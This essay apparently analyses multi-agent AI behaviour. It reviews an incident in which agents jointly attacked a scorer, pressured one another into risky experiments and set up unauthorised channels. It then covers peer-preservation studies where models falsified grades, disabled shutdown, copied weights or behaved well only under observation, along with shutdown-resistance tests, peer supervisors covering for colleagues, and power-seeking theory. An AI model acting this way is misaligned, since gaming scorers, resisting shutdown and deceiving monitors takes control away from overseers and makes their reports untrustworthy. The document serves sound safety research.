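An agent called 49903 proposed an experiment that would send information to the others only after the agent running it had submitted its work and stopped. A malfunction could make that agent fail its task, and it would never see the experiment's result. Several agents with little computing budget left soon ran it without being recruited. One reasoned that the information was "not useful to us, but shared pool", and went ahead.

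Later, an agent that had become the main coordinator assigned long-running agents to recruit volunteers. The recruiters looked for agents near the end of their budgets and asked them to take the risk. One agent accepted a test that might cause a permanent crash. It said it would report back but never did, and its transcript ends right after the test. Other agents on the board warned against repeating the test. Another volunteer was allowed to go ahead only if it accepted "permadeath". It ran the experiment, believing that it was poisoned and could not repair its own chances.

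Some agents hesitated. KAM1196A promised to run an experiment, then tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent urged it to keep its word, arguing that KAM1196A was already poisoned and that the information would save hundreds. KAM1196A noted a gut feeling against throwing away its remaining budget, but concluded that fairness and the benefit to others favoured going ahead. Wijk and colleagues could not confirm that it did. An agent with a very large budget also objected that it would forfeit its own chance, but gave in after others pressed it, reasoning that its prospects might already be close to zero. Wijk and colleagues don't know how that experiment ended either.

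Agent 49903, which had first proposed the experiments, planned a more ambitious version for its own turn but removed it minutes before submitting. It estimated the risk to its task at more than 10 per cent, and perhaps more than 20, and expected the method to help in fewer than 5 per cent of cases.

In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), Cotra calls the agents' willingness to take such risks "peer altruism" and says that they pressed each other in a very human way to accept sacrifices. The pressure suggests that they did not have a fully shared goal. Members of a team in Marschak and Radner's sense need only the facts, because they already agree on what to do about them. Some of the recruiters' messages supplied facts, such as the number of agents who might benefit. But the recruiters also appealed to agents to keep their promises, which makes sense only if the listener might prefer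 to break them. KAM1196A's reluctance and 49903's withdrawal also look more like partial concern for the group than a fully shared goal.

### Why the agents may have accepted the risk

Team theory recommends choosing volunteers the way the recruiters did. In the earlier example with two agents, the one with less work left should run the test. But this choice makes the volunteers' motives hard to measure, because an agent with almost nothing to lose can volunteer with very little concern for others.

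Suppose an experiment would raise the chance of passing by one percentage point for each of 200 other agents, so that two more of them pass on average. An agent that would lose a 50 per cent chance of passing its own task by volunteering should accept only if w is above 0.25. If it thinks its own chance is 1 per cent, the threshold falls to 0.005. Most of the volunteers seem to have believed their chances were closer to 1 per cent than to 50. They were wrong about the scorer, so many may have given up a far better chance than they realised, but their motives depend on what they believed.

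The agent with the very large budget is a stronger case because it had more time left to find a solution, but it agreed only after deciding that its prospects were poor. These cases show that agents would take risks for the group when they thought they had little to lose. They are weak evidence about what an agent with a good chance of passing would do.

Expected personal benefit explains much of the other cooperation. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model label the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour with the most new arrivals. An agent could have several motives. Of these agents, 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts. Only 21 mentioned helping peers, strengthening the group or returning a favour. The investigators did not have time to inspect the labels closely, but on these figures,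 most agents had a reason to join even if they cared only about their own task.

The investigators also saw no sign of free-riding, in which agents leave the shared work to others and collect the benefit. An agent stuck on an impossible task had little else to use its budget on, so it gave up little by helping. The absence of free-riding would be surprising in a group of selfish agents with plenty of other things to do. Agents still preferred work that was useful for their own tasks, and a few worked only on those tasks.

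Personal benefit explains the self-risking experiments less well. Some of these experiments could have helped the volunteer if they had worked. But an agent that has stopped running can't use information that arrives afterwards, and some agents wrote that they understood this.

Obedience is another possible explanation. Agents on the message board received requests and assignments from other agents, which Wijk and colleagues say they may have taken as instructions. In the sample of 100, 25 joined the attack at least partly because of an assignment. KAM1196A reasoned that it should obey the collective. An agent that treats a colleague's request as an order can sacrifice itself without caring about the group. However, obedience does not explain why volunteers came forward before the recruiters did, or why some agents delayed or withdrew.

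OpenAI attributes the cooperation to training. It trains its leading models to divide work and exchange information through a collaboration tool. During the training of some models, including the one behind most of the incident, agents occasionally improvised their own channels when the tool was switched off, and training then reinforced this behaviour. OpenAI believes it began as a generalisation from training with the tool, where working with other agents is rewarded. In one training run, the rate of serious unauthorised communication, such as sharing data that agents weren't supposed to share, rose sharply.

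This account explains why agents that were supposed to be alone so readily joined a group. It doesn't show whether they had learned to value the group's success, to follow requests, or to share whatever they found. The same training could have produced any of these. An agent that only had a habit of sharing would probably not weigh its own loss against the group's gain, as several of these agents did in their reasoning. But that reasoning may be a poor guide to what caused their actions, particularly when it contains language about honour and fairness that the models learned from human text.

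The evidence can't settle the matter. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI requested the outside analysis and limited it to events between 7 and 13 July. The investigators' remit did not include how the behaviour arose in training. They had no access to the main model, so they could not rerun an agent with a larger budget, or without a recruiter's message, to see if it still volunteered. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their text before publication, although the investigators state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it.

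There was also far too much material for three people to read in six days on site, so Wijk and colleagues left most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident. They found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and warn that its summaries may make the agents look better motivated and better coordinated than they were. This is a particular problem for a finding of altruism. They searched for examples of agents helping others at no clear benefit to themselves and found many, but do not report how many agents refused requests for such help. The incident therefore shows that some agents accepted serious risks to their own tasks, but not how common this was.

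### Handing over to a duplicate

The agent that started the main message board, PHASEONE10841, had a limited budget. About ten hours later, a new agent arrived with the same task and a much larger budget, and asked for its notes. PHASEONE10841 sent them, reasoning that the newcomer could take over the research. Wijk and colleagues report that the newcomer then became the main coordinator. It organised hundreds of agents and, while it was active, sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board.

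PHASEONE10841 shared its notes, which made it easier to replace. If it had put its own position first, it could have kept its knowledge to itself and made the others depend on it. The sharing fits Bostrom's suggestion that, for software that can copy itself, the goal's continuity may matter more than a particular program's survival.

PHASEONE10841 also gave up little in the handover. It kept running and later tested other agents' discoveries. Since it had the same task as its successor, it could use anything the successor found, so an agent concerned only with its own task might also have shared its notes. The handover is better evidence that agents readily passed on knowledge and leadership than that they were willing to be shut down for the group.

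The group did not cope as well when it lost many members at once. Around 01:30 UTC on 12 July, many agents stopped, probably because an outside process ended their runs. They included many of the attack's most important coordinators, and by early that day all eleven of the agents the analysis ranked highest had stopped. Activity on the board fell sharply. The calculation for interchangeable members predicts that losing one agent has a small effect and losing many has a large one, and coordinators are harder to replace than most members. But the attack had also failed to produce useful information about the scorer, so the remaining agents had less reason to continue it.

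This episode does not test whether the agents would have resisted the group's shutdown. They apparently had no warning of it, and although the investigators searched the full set of transcripts twelve times, they never looked specifically for attempts to avoid shutdown.

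## Protecting other members from shutdown

An agent that works alone can protect only itself from shutdown. If an agent in a group learns that an operator plans to shut down another member, it may have a reason to interfere even though its own survival isn't at stake. The other member may be useful for the agent's own task or may be working towards the same goal, or the agent may value that member for its own sake.

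These motives predict different behaviour. Suppose a coding agent has 20 jobs left and completes 60 per cent of its jobs when it works alone. With a skilled reviewer it completes 80 per cent, so keeping that reviewer running adds 4 completed jobs. A reviewer that never finds a mistake adds none, and one that introduces mistakes and lowers the rate to 50 per cent loses 2. An agent that cared only about its jobs would protect the skilled reviewer, make no effort to protect the useless one and prefer that the harmful one be shut down. It would also accept the skilled reviewer's shutdown if the operator promised an equally good replacement.

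When agents share a goal, one can have a reason to protect another from shutdown even if the other never helps it directly. For example, two agents that search different archives for the same document have this reason even if they never exchange a message. The reason depends on what each adds to the search, so it disappears for a colleague that adds nothing or that the group can easily replace.

An agent that values a colleague for itself would behave differently. A simple way to write its reason for protecting the colleague is

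B = u + v

where u is what the colleague adds to the agent's other goals, which can be negative, and v is the value the agent places on the colleague's survival for its own sake. The agent protects the colleague if B is greater than the cost of doing so, including the cost of disobeying an instruction. If v is worth 3 jobs, the agent has some reason to protect even the harmful reviewer, because −2 + 3 = 1.

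An experimenter can therefore look for v by giving an agent a useless or hostile colleague. Measuring u is harder because people often grow fond of colleagues who help them, and if agents do the same, v will rise along with u. Either motive could then explain why an agent protects helpful colleagues more.

### The Potter study

In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter, Crispino and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind on eight models. Three came from Chinese companies (DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 4.7), two from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5), two from Google (Gemini 3 Pro and Flash) and one from OpenAI (GPT-5.2). The researchers found models acting to keep another model running although nobody had told them to, and called this peer-preservation.

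Each model worked for a fictional company on a task where following its instructions would lead to another model's shutdown. In one of the six scenarios, the model graded the other model's financial results for a year. They showed steady losses, and company rules required the lowest grade, which would trigger a shutdown. In another, it marked 20 of the other model's answers, which the researchers had designed to fall below the pass mark. Two scenarios varied this marking task. In one, the model had access to the shutdown settings, and in the other, the researchers told it in some runs that people were monitoring it. In the last two scenarios, the model moved or deleted files on a server that was about to close. The server held the other model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

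The researchers also varied the two agents' relationship through a record of their past work, which gave them a trust score of 9.5 out of 10 if the peer was cooperative, 5.2 if it was neutral and 2.1 if it was uncooperative. The model found this record in a company file or in its own stored memory, and in some runs the prompt mentioned it too.

All eight models protected peers to some extent. They gave false grades, disabled shutdown, copied weights to another server, or behaved well only when they believed someone was watching. The most detailed published rates come from press accounts of an earlier version of the study, which tested seven models. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of a cooperative peer in 99.7 per cent of trials, and that Gemini 3 Pro copied a peer's weights in up to 97 per cent. *From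 Safety Risk to Design Principle* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro disabled shutdown in up to 95 per cent.

Gizmodo's *LLMs Will Protect Each Other if Threatened, Study Finds* reports that GLM 4.7 mostly gave false grades. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused openly more often than any other model. It called the shutdown "unethical" and "harmful", argued that the peer deserved an appeal, and sometimes tried to talk the user out of it. An open refusal still obstructs the operator, but the operator knows about it.

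These rates are peaks from 144 combinations of eight models, six scenarios and three kinds of peer, so they are a poor guide to typical rates. The pattern across peers is more informative. Models protected cooperative peers most, but they also protected peers that they recognised as uncooperative. If those peers were useless to them, v must have been above zero. A trust score of 2.1 doesn't quite establish that the peers were useless, because an agent that is unpleasant to work with may still do useful work for the company.

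Protecting a peer is also difficult to treat as an ordinary instrumental drive. The chess robot resists shutdown to continue its assigned task, whereas a model that inflates a failing peer's grade is failing at its own task. Protecting the peer could be instrumental only to some other goal of the model, such as good results on future joint projects, and the experimenters had not assigned any such goal.

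### Self-preservation with and without a peer

Potter and colleagues also threatened the tested models themselves with shutdown, sometimes with a peer in the scenario and sometimes without. This is the most direct comparison of how the same agent behaves alone and with a peer. Yang, in *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, made a similar comparison with GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3. The table gives the rate of self-preservation for three models. The Gemini 3 Pro figures are from the Potter study, as Kahn reports them, and the others are from Yang.

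| Model | No peer | Peer present |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 31% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 43% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2% | 83% |

Yang sorts the four models into three profiles: covert override of the instruction, refusal on principle, and full compliance.

Redundancy should produce a decrease instead of this increase. An interchangeable colleague that works half the time should halve an agent's reason to protect itself. But if the agents need each other, an increase is expected, because the loss of one ends the work of both. Gemini 3 Flash gave a reason that could be read this way when it wrote that its peer would "lose its partner", though the phrase could refer to either unfinished work or loneliness.

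Adding a peer also introduces language about trust and past collaboration, and the model may respond to that language as it would to a story about companions. Two changes to the experiment would help test this. One is to replace the peer with a human colleague who has the same record. The other is to tell the model that its peer can take over all its work. An agent that protects itself for the sake of the work should then resist shutdown less, while an agent that has learned a story about loyal partners would have no particular reason to behave differently.

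### The replication

An independent team repeated the core experiments in 2026 on five of the eight models. In most scenarios, it also found that the models favoured their peers, and favoured cooperative peers more, but the size of the effect was less stable. Rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the original ones, while those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. The original researchers also got different results when they reran Gemini 3 Flash with their set-up unchanged, possibly because Google had altered the model in the meantime. The study's most quoted figure, 99.7 per cent, comes from Gemini 3 Flash, the model whose rates changed most.

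The replication reports its sample size inconsistently. The text gives 50 runs for each combination of model, scenario and peer, but the table of settings lists 100 and gives 50 as the original study's number. This affects how precise the rates are. If a model's true rate is 50 per cent, 50 runs will usually produce a result between about 36 and 64 per cent, and 100 runs will usually produce one between about 40 and 60. The change in Gemini 3 Flash is too large to look like chance with either number of runs. The replication also repeated only the behaviours for which the original study had found statistically significant effects. Effects chosen this way tend to shrink when measured again, so some decline would not be surprising.

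The team's most useful addition was a condition with a human peer, which kept the history the same but replaced the failing AI with an employee whom the company would dismiss after a low score. Across four models, the rates of protection for the human and the AI did not differ significantly. At either sample size, a real difference of 10 points could have gone undetected in any one comparison, so the two rates may not be equal. The comparison also covers only grading, because copying files can't save an employee. Still, a strong preference for protecting other AIs should have produced a visible difference.

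In the Qwen3.5 family, which ranges from 2 billion to 397 billion parameters, larger models generally protected peers less, though the decline was not steady, and the preference for cooperative peers appeared only in some cases. The smallest model often failed to look up its history with the peer, but a one-sentence reminder raised the share of runs in which it did from about 46 to 99 per cent. The decline with size is some evidence that peer-preservation does not come from careful planning. If it did, the better planners in the family should show more of it. But larger models may also protect peers less because they recognise tests more often, and Gemini 3 Pro, a very capable model, had high rates of peer-preservation.

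More reasoning did not have a consistent effect either. It increased peer-preservation in Gemini 3 Flash, reduced it in GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5, and showed no clear pattern in Kimi K3, a newer model. However, the Kimi models' written reasoning is evidence against simple misunderstanding. In 99 per cent of the Kimi K2.5 transcripts with misaligned behaviour, the model noticed the conflict with its instructions and gave a reason to go ahead. A small AI model labelled the transcripts, and the stated reasons may not be the real cause of the behaviour.

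To see where in training the behaviour arises, the team tested OLMo-3-7B, an open model, after three successive stages. The first stage teaches the model to follow examples, the second applies preference optimisation, and the third produces the finished model. The combined rate of the four behaviours changed little, at 16.3, 17.5 and 15.1 per cent, but copying weights fell from 9.1 to 2.8 per cent while behaving well only under observation rose from 0.7 to 5.0 per cent. A developer who measured only the copying would have reported a drop of more than two-thirds. The model could not use tools before the first stage, so the team couldn't test whether the tendency was already there.

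### Doubts about shutdown experiments

Critics had already questioned the experiments on self-preservation, and some of their objections also apply to experiments on protecting peers. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) examines a well-known experiment in which thirteen models solved mathematics problems. Partway through, the models learned that asking for another problem would trigger their shutdown. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided shutdown between 88 and 95 per cent of the time. When they were instructed to accept shutdown, the rate fell to 0 for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2 per cent only when it was told that shutdown had priority over every other instruction.

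Google DeepMind's interpretability team followed this up in 2025. Thorstad recounts that the resistance of three leading models disappeared completely when the team explained exactly how to comply. It also disappeared when the team told the models that it would wipe them and replace them with a more capable system. This is close to promising the chess robot a successor, and the result counts against the idea that these models valued their own survival. It fits both concern for the work and confusion about the request.

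Critics also question how experimenters describe the goal. Kahn reports that in March 2026, Google DeepMind researchers traced much of the earlier blackmail and sabotage to prompts that stressed the importance of achieving the model's goal. Without such language, scheming for self-preservation fell to almost nothing, and businesses almost never use such language in their own prompts. *SchemeArena* (2026) similarly found that adding a long-term goal sharply increased scheming in all five agents tested, although some scheming remained without it. However, the effect of particular phrases may be hard to predict. *Testing Scheming Drivers on Instrumental Convergence Evals* reports that phrases encouraging long-term thinking and agency had opposite effects on Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview depending on the rest of the prompt.

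Dawn Song, who led the Potter study, told Kahn that her team's prompts did not stress the importance of the task. If so, the DeepMind finding does not account for peer-preservation. Stressing the task might even reduce peer-preservation, because the task was to grade honestly or delete the files. The scenarios did stress the relationship between the agents, however. A company that uses several agents is unlikely to give each one a trust score for the others and then ask it to shut one of them down.

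The Potter team addressed part of this concern by running the weight-copying scenarios in software that companies use to build agents. Gemini 3.1 Pro still copied the weights frequently, though the situation was invented. In the file scenarios, a model may also have saved the weights as a precaution against permanent data loss. To test this, the researchers could replace the weights with an equally valuable database and see whether the model saves that too.

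More ordinary tests of lone agents produce much lower rates. Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (*ShutdownMod*, 2026) inserted requests to stop into records of coding work and gave seven recent models a way to verify that the request came from their operator. Over 63,000 tests, the models failed to comply in 0.8 per cent of cases on one set of coding tasks, 3.6 per cent on another, and 1.4 per cent in recorded sessions with real developers. The highest rate for any model in any of these three settings was 11.7 per cent, for Qwen 3.8 27B. Models that carried on often wrote that the task came first or that they had nearly finished, which sounds more like Omohundro's argument than like fear. Many others doubted that the request was genuine or gave no reason.

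Without the means of verification, Qwen's rate on the harder set rose to 47.5 per cent, and Claude Fable 5's rose from 0 to 23 per cent. Some models made the opposite mistake. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, stopped in 26 of 32 runs in which the researchers had hidden a fake order in the data it was reading. A group whose members obey every message telling them to stop is easy to shut down, but any faulty member can then shut down the others.

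Biyani and colleagues also asked two other models to score each transcript from 0 to 1 on how much it looked like a test. The developer sessions averaged 0.79, close to the 0.81 for transcripts of real use, while the two sets of coding tasks scored 0.95 and 0.98. The method measures only whether an agent obeys a request that has arrived, so it would miss an agent that had stopped the operator from sending one. None of the tests included a peer, but the same method could insert a request to shut down a colleague into a record of two agents at work, which would make the peer experiments much less staged.

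### What could explain the protection

Potter and colleagues do not claim to know why models protect each other from shutdown. They suggest a general aversion to harming other agents, or "perhaps something resembling AI solidarity" (quoted in Rogelberg, *The AI kill switch just got harder to find*, 2026). They also consider role-play and patterns from human text. *From Safety Risk to Design Principle* notes that they define peer-preservation by what models do, without claiming that the models have social motives. Peter Wallich, an outside critic, finds the idea of solidarity between models too anthropomorphic (*AI Models Lie, Cheat, and Steal to Protect Other Models*, AI News, 2026, reposted from Wired).

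Solidarity among AIs has the weakest support, because models protected a human employee about as much as another model. There is some evidence of favouritism in *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), which tested how readily models adopt the majority view of different groups and found that they favoured groups of AIs most. It suggests that models learned this from text in which people trust insiders and doubt outsiders. But the models did not discount the views of human groups, and they showed some bias even with meaningless labels such as Blue and Green. A model that tends to believe other AIs also may not be willing to break rules for them.

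An instrumental drive explains why models protected cooperative peers more, and it could also lead them to protect a helpful human. It doesn't easily explain why they protected uncooperative peers, or why a model would sacrifice its assigned task for a benefit that the scenario never promised. Thorstad argues that even if self-preservation helps with one of an agent's goals, the agent may have other goals, such as respecting what people want, that count against resisting shutdown. Whether it resists depends on all its goals and how much weight each has. The same applies to protecting a peer, and in these experiments the user's instructions should have counted against doing so.

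Aversion to harm fits more of the results. It predicts similar protection for humans and AIs, and some protection for uncooperative peers, since most people would hesitate to get even an unpleasant colleague dismissed. It also fits Claude Haiku 4.5's objections. Anthropic trains Claude on a written constitution that tells it not to help harm others. Kahn notes that "others" seems to mean humans there, but that the document also describes Anthropic's commitment to preserve the weights of retired models. Claude could have learned from this that deleting a model is serious. If aversion to harm is the cause, models should protect a peer less when they know that the operator will keep a copy of the peer's weights and can restart it at any time.

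Aversion to harm doesn't explain why many models acted in secret when they could have objected openly. Imitation might, since characters in human stories often lie to save a friend and less often object formally. Imitation also fits the models' sensitivity to their history with the peer. But it can accommodate almost any result, because human text contains examples of both loyalty and betrayal. A useful version would have to predict which details matter. For example, it could predict that models will protect a peer less when the record of past cooperation is rewritten as a dull table of completion rates, even if the table shows that the peer is just as useful.

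More than one of these explanations can be true, and different models may have different motives. The best current reading is that the models learned from human text and safety training that it is bad to end a colleague's existence, and that a good working relationship makes that lesson seem more relevant or the peer seem more useful. On that reading, v is above zero for many models but isn't specific to AI. This would also distinguish the experiments from the Hugging Face incident, in which most agents that joined the attack expected some benefit for their own tasks.

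### Members that grade each other

Whatever the motive, peer-preservation weakens designs in which agents check one another. A shared reluctance to report is a common-cause failure, just like a shared error. Suppose a supervising agent recognises 90 per cent of failing colleagues but covers up for 30 per cent of those it recognises, so that it reports only 63 per cent. If a second supervisor with the same habits decided independently, the two together would report about 86 per cent. But if both protect the same colleagues, perhaps because those colleagues have friendly records, the figure is only about 69 per cent, and more supervisors of the same kind could not raise it above 70.

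A partial remedy is to have one agent do the grading and a person decide what follows from the grade. A supervisor that doesn't know a low grade leads to shutdown has no reason to inflate the grade to prevent it. Removing names and work histories from the material would also make it harder to favour a familiar colleague. These measures fail if the supervisor can find out the consequences anyway, and the models in the Potter study learned about their peers from ordinary company files.

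## Power among members whose goals only partly agree

An agent has power over its colleagues if it grades them, assigns their work or controls the computing budget. Members who fully shared a goal would want that power to go to whoever could use it best. If their goals only partly agree, several members may want it for themselves, and how strongly they compete depends on what each could achieve with it.

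### Measuring power

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Imagine an agent that will soon receive a goal but does not yet know which one. The better it can expect to do from its present state, the more POWER it has there (the capitals mark the technical term):

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

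The reward function R gives each state a number, and V* is the most reward the agent can collect over time if it starts in state s. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how far ahead the agent looks, since a reward t steps away counts γᵗ as much as an immediate one. E is the average over many possible reward functions. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the starting state, which the agent gets whatever it does. The factor in front converts the total into an average reward per step.

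Suppose the reward for being in any place is a random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. A robot that is permanently off has one possible future, so its POWER is the average of one such number, 1/2. A robot that can settle in either of two workshops will choose the better one, so its POWER is the average of the larger of two such numbers, 2/3. If the second workshop is replaced with a storeroom where the robot can't stay for more than one step, the robot can choose between the two places only every other step, and its POWER is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ).

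| State | What the robot can do | POWER at γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Permanently off | Stay off | 0.50 |
| Workshop beside a storeroom | Stay, or visit the storeroom every other step | 0.59 |
| Workshop beside another workshop | Settle in either one | 0.67 |

The formulas come from Turner and colleagues, who use abstract states instead of rooms. They point out that the ranking depends on which goals are possible. If the only possible goal were to be off, the first state would have the most POWER. But they prove that in many environments, most reward functions favour keeping options open. If one state offers a copy of another's options and some extra ones, swapping the rewards turns every goal that favours the smaller set into one that favours the larger. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) explains that, because shutdown removes nearly every option, the theorem suggests that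 many agents would resist it.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) limits this argument by proving that no measure of power useful for nearly every goal can rank all the options an agent might face. It argues that power-seeking is easier to predict when an agent has a chance of absolute or near-absolute power. An orchestrator that could take control of every other agent has such a chance. When a member without that chance must choose between managing the tests and managing the documentation, it may be that neither job gives it more power than the other.

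### Two agents and two kinds of agreement

With a second agent present, what the first can achieve from a state depends on what the second does. Even if both play as well as possible against each other, an agent's POWER may depend on which equilibrium they reach, since many games have several equilibria (sets of strategies that no player can improve on alone).

Harris and Suo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, avoid this difficulty by having their two agents learn one after the other. Agent H, which stands for a human, first learns the best way to act for each of many goals while the other agent moves at random. H then stops learning, and agent A, which stands for a powerful AI, learns the best response to H's fixed behaviour, again for many goals. Harris and Suo then calculate each agent's POWER from its average future reward when the two act together. A has adapted to H, but H still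 acts as if A moved at random.

One correlation, β, compares the agents' rewards. It is 1 if both agents always have the same final goal and 0 if their goals are unrelated. A second correlation, α, compares the agents' POWER across all the states they could be in. It is positive if states that give one agent more POWER tend to give the other more too, and negative if they tend to give the other less.

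α and β can differ. For example, one robot might deliver mail and another clean windows in a building with one lift. Neither robot's goal depends on the other's work, so β is 0. Whichever robot controls the lift can do its job better while the other has to wait, so α is negative.

### The gridworld experiments

The smallest experiment placed two agents on a three-by-three grid. They could share a cell, so neither could block the other, and there were 81 possible combinations of positions. An agent alone on this grid has the most POWER in the centre, which is at most two steps from any other cell.

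When both agents had identical rewards, α was 1 by construction, because they always received the same reward at the same moment. H had slightly more POWER with A in the centre and H in a corner (0.921) than with the positions reversed (0.914), because A had adapted to H and could make better use of the central position for their common goal. A member that fully shares the group's goal can therefore still have reason to seek a powerful position, and the other members have the same reason to let it do so.

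With unrelated rewards, α fell to about −0.5. H had less POWER when A was in the centre, even though A could not get in its way. This happened because each agent's reward depended on both agents' positions, so H faced a new set of rewards whenever A moved. If each agent's reward had depended only on its own position, its POWER would also have depended only on that position, and α across the 81 combinations would have been exactly zero. Unrelated goals led to competition here because each agent could change something that mattered to the other, which is also possible when agents edit the same files but mostly not when they have separate files and budgets.

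To test intermediate cases, the researchers gave both agents the same goal with probability β and unrelated goals otherwise. α rose above zero only when β reached about 0.2, so a little agreement was not enough to offset the competition. This threshold would change with a different grid or another way of mixing goals. Because α is an average over all states, agents can still compete in some states when it is zero. For example, two friends building a house together in Minecraft still can't both mine the same block of gold.

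β can also be misleading. Two agents might agree about almost every outcome, except that the very best outcome for one is among the worst for the other. β would be high, and a capable agent would still head for the outcome its colleague most wants to avoid.

### Longer plans and blocked corridors

In a larger experiment, the agents moved around a 31-cell maze. Harris had already shown that a lone short-sighted agent has the most POWER at the maze's junctions, where it has several immediate moves. A far-sighted agent's POWER is concentrated in a few central cells from which it can reach the whole maze quickly. He took this as a hint that far-sighted agents might compete over those cells. The table shows α for two agents with unrelated goals.

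| How far the agents look ahead | They may share a cell | They may not share a cell |
|---|---|---|
| Short (γ = 0.1) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Long (γ = 0.99) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

When the agents could pass through each other, the far-sighted pair was less opposed than the short-sighted pair, which does not support the suggestion. Forbidding them to share a cell made α more negative for the far-sighted pair and less negative for the short-sighted pair. The short-sighted agents lost immediate moves whenever they stood next to each other, and α became less negative because this gave them a small common interest in keeping apart.

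For the far-sighted pair, the rule let A trap H in a dead-end corridor of the maze by standing at its exit. A's POWER was highest when H was in one of the corridor's two vulnerable cells and A was two steps from blocking the exit. This advantage appeared rather suddenly once γ rose above about 0.9. Agents that look only a few steps ahead may therefore seem harmless to each other in a test, while more far-sighted agents in the same environment compete.

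In reply to a reader, Harris noted that A preferred to keep its options open rather than block the corridor, because standing guard would have tied it to one spot. A benefited from being able to block H even if it never did. Similarly, a member of a group may want control over a colleague's permissions or budget without planning to cut the colleague off. An operator who looked only for members that had locked out a colleague would miss members seeking this kind of control.

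Harris and Suo describe their findings as examples rather than a systematic study. The order in which their agents learn also fits a human facing a fast AI better than it fits two copies of a model that start work together. If H could keep learning, it might avoid the corridor. Because A knows exactly how H will behave, their setup also lacks the uncertainty that led Omohundro to expect each copy to protect itself.

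### When one member's gain is another's loss

Jacob Stavrianos, in a project supervised by Turner, treats the players as equals. He defines a player's POWER as the most it could expect to get by changing its own action while everyone else kept to their strategies, averaged over its possible goals. He proves that in constant-sum games, where the players' payoffs add up to a fixed total c, their POWER adds up to at least c, and to exactly c only when every player is already doing as well as it can against the others.

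For example, suppose two agents compete for one unit of computing time, and each chooses the left or right queue. The first agent gets the unit if they choose the same queue, and the second gets it if they choose different ones. If both always choose the left queue, the first agent gets the unit, but the second could get it by switching. Each therefore has a POWER of 1, and the total is 2 although there is only one unit. If both choose at random, neither can expect more than half a unit with any strategy, so the total is 1.

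The proof follows the same reasoning. A player's POWER is at least the payoff it expects, and the players' payoffs add up to c. Any total POWER above c comes from opportunities that some player is missing. As the players improve, they stop missing these opportunities, and the total falls to c. From then on, a player can gain POWER only if another loses it. Stavrianos calls this power-scarcity and suggests that it may explain why agents would begin to fight over resources only once they are sufficiently advanced.

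None of this holds when the agents share a goal, because their payoffs no longer have a fixed total. For example, the rule could instead give both agents one unit when they choose the same queue and nothing otherwise. If they choose at random, each expects half a unit and neither can do better alone, so their POWER totals 1. If they agree on the left queue, each has a POWER of 1, so better play doubles the total to 2 without reducing either agent's POWER.

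Stavrianos suspects that players with identical rewards have the greatest possible total POWER. The example of two agents choosing at random shows that players with a shared goal must also coordinate to reach that total. A follow-up, *game theoretic alignment in terms of attainable utility*, hypothesizes a general link between agreement and scarcity, with fixed-total and shared-payoff games as the two extremes.

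### How much concern makes a member share

Partial group concern lies between these extremes. Suppose a planner and a coder work in the same group, and each controls some spare computing time. A member that seizes its spare time gains 1 unit for its own task. A member that shares it gives the other member 3 units. The planner's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Coder shares | Coder seizes |
|---|---|---|
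| Planner shares | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Planner seizes | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

The group does best if both share. But a planner that cares only about its own task should seize no matter what the coder does, because it gets 4 instead of 3 if the coder shares and 1 instead of 0 if the coder seizes. Now suppose the planner adds w times the coder's payoff to its own.

| Weight w | Coder shares: share or seize | Coder seizes: share or seize | Planner's best choice |
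|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 or 4 | 0 or 1 | Seize |
| 0.2 | 3.6 or 4 | 0.8 or 1.2 | Seize |
| 1/3 | 4 or 4 | 1.33 or 1.33 | Either |
| 0.5 | 4.5 or 4 | 2 or 1.5 | Share |
| 1 | 6 or 4 | 4 or 2 | Share |

The planner's best choice changes at w = 1/3. This follows from the earlier rule wb > c, with a benefit of 3 for the colleague and a cost of 1 for the planner. A small change in concern across that point reverses the planner's behaviour, while a larger change from 0 to 0.3 has no visible effect.

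A planner with w = 0.2 can still support growth of the whole group. If new servers gave each member 2 more units, the planner would value them at 2 + 0.2 × 2 = 2.4. It would still seize, because the servers add the same 2.4 to every figure in its row of the table. The same planner would oppose an expansion that gave the coder 4 more units but made the planner lose 1 unit and its place in the group. The group would gain 3 units overall, but the planner would value the change at −1 + 0.2 × 4 = −0.2. Support for growth is therefore weak evidence that a member will share, or that it will accept a smaller role when the group needs it to.

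Members that don't care about each other can reach the same result by contract. The payoffs in the table come from *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2023), in which each player keeps a share s of its own reward and gives the rest to the other. Sharing becomes the best choice for both when s is below 3/4. At s = 3/4, a player receives a third as much from each unit its partner earns as from each unit it earns itself, so the threshold is the same as before. Such a contract works only if the agents can make binding agreements and both value what they exchange.

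It also becomes more expensive as the group grows. If sharing still produces 3 units but spreads them evenly over all the other members of a group of n, each member must keep less than

3/(n + 2)

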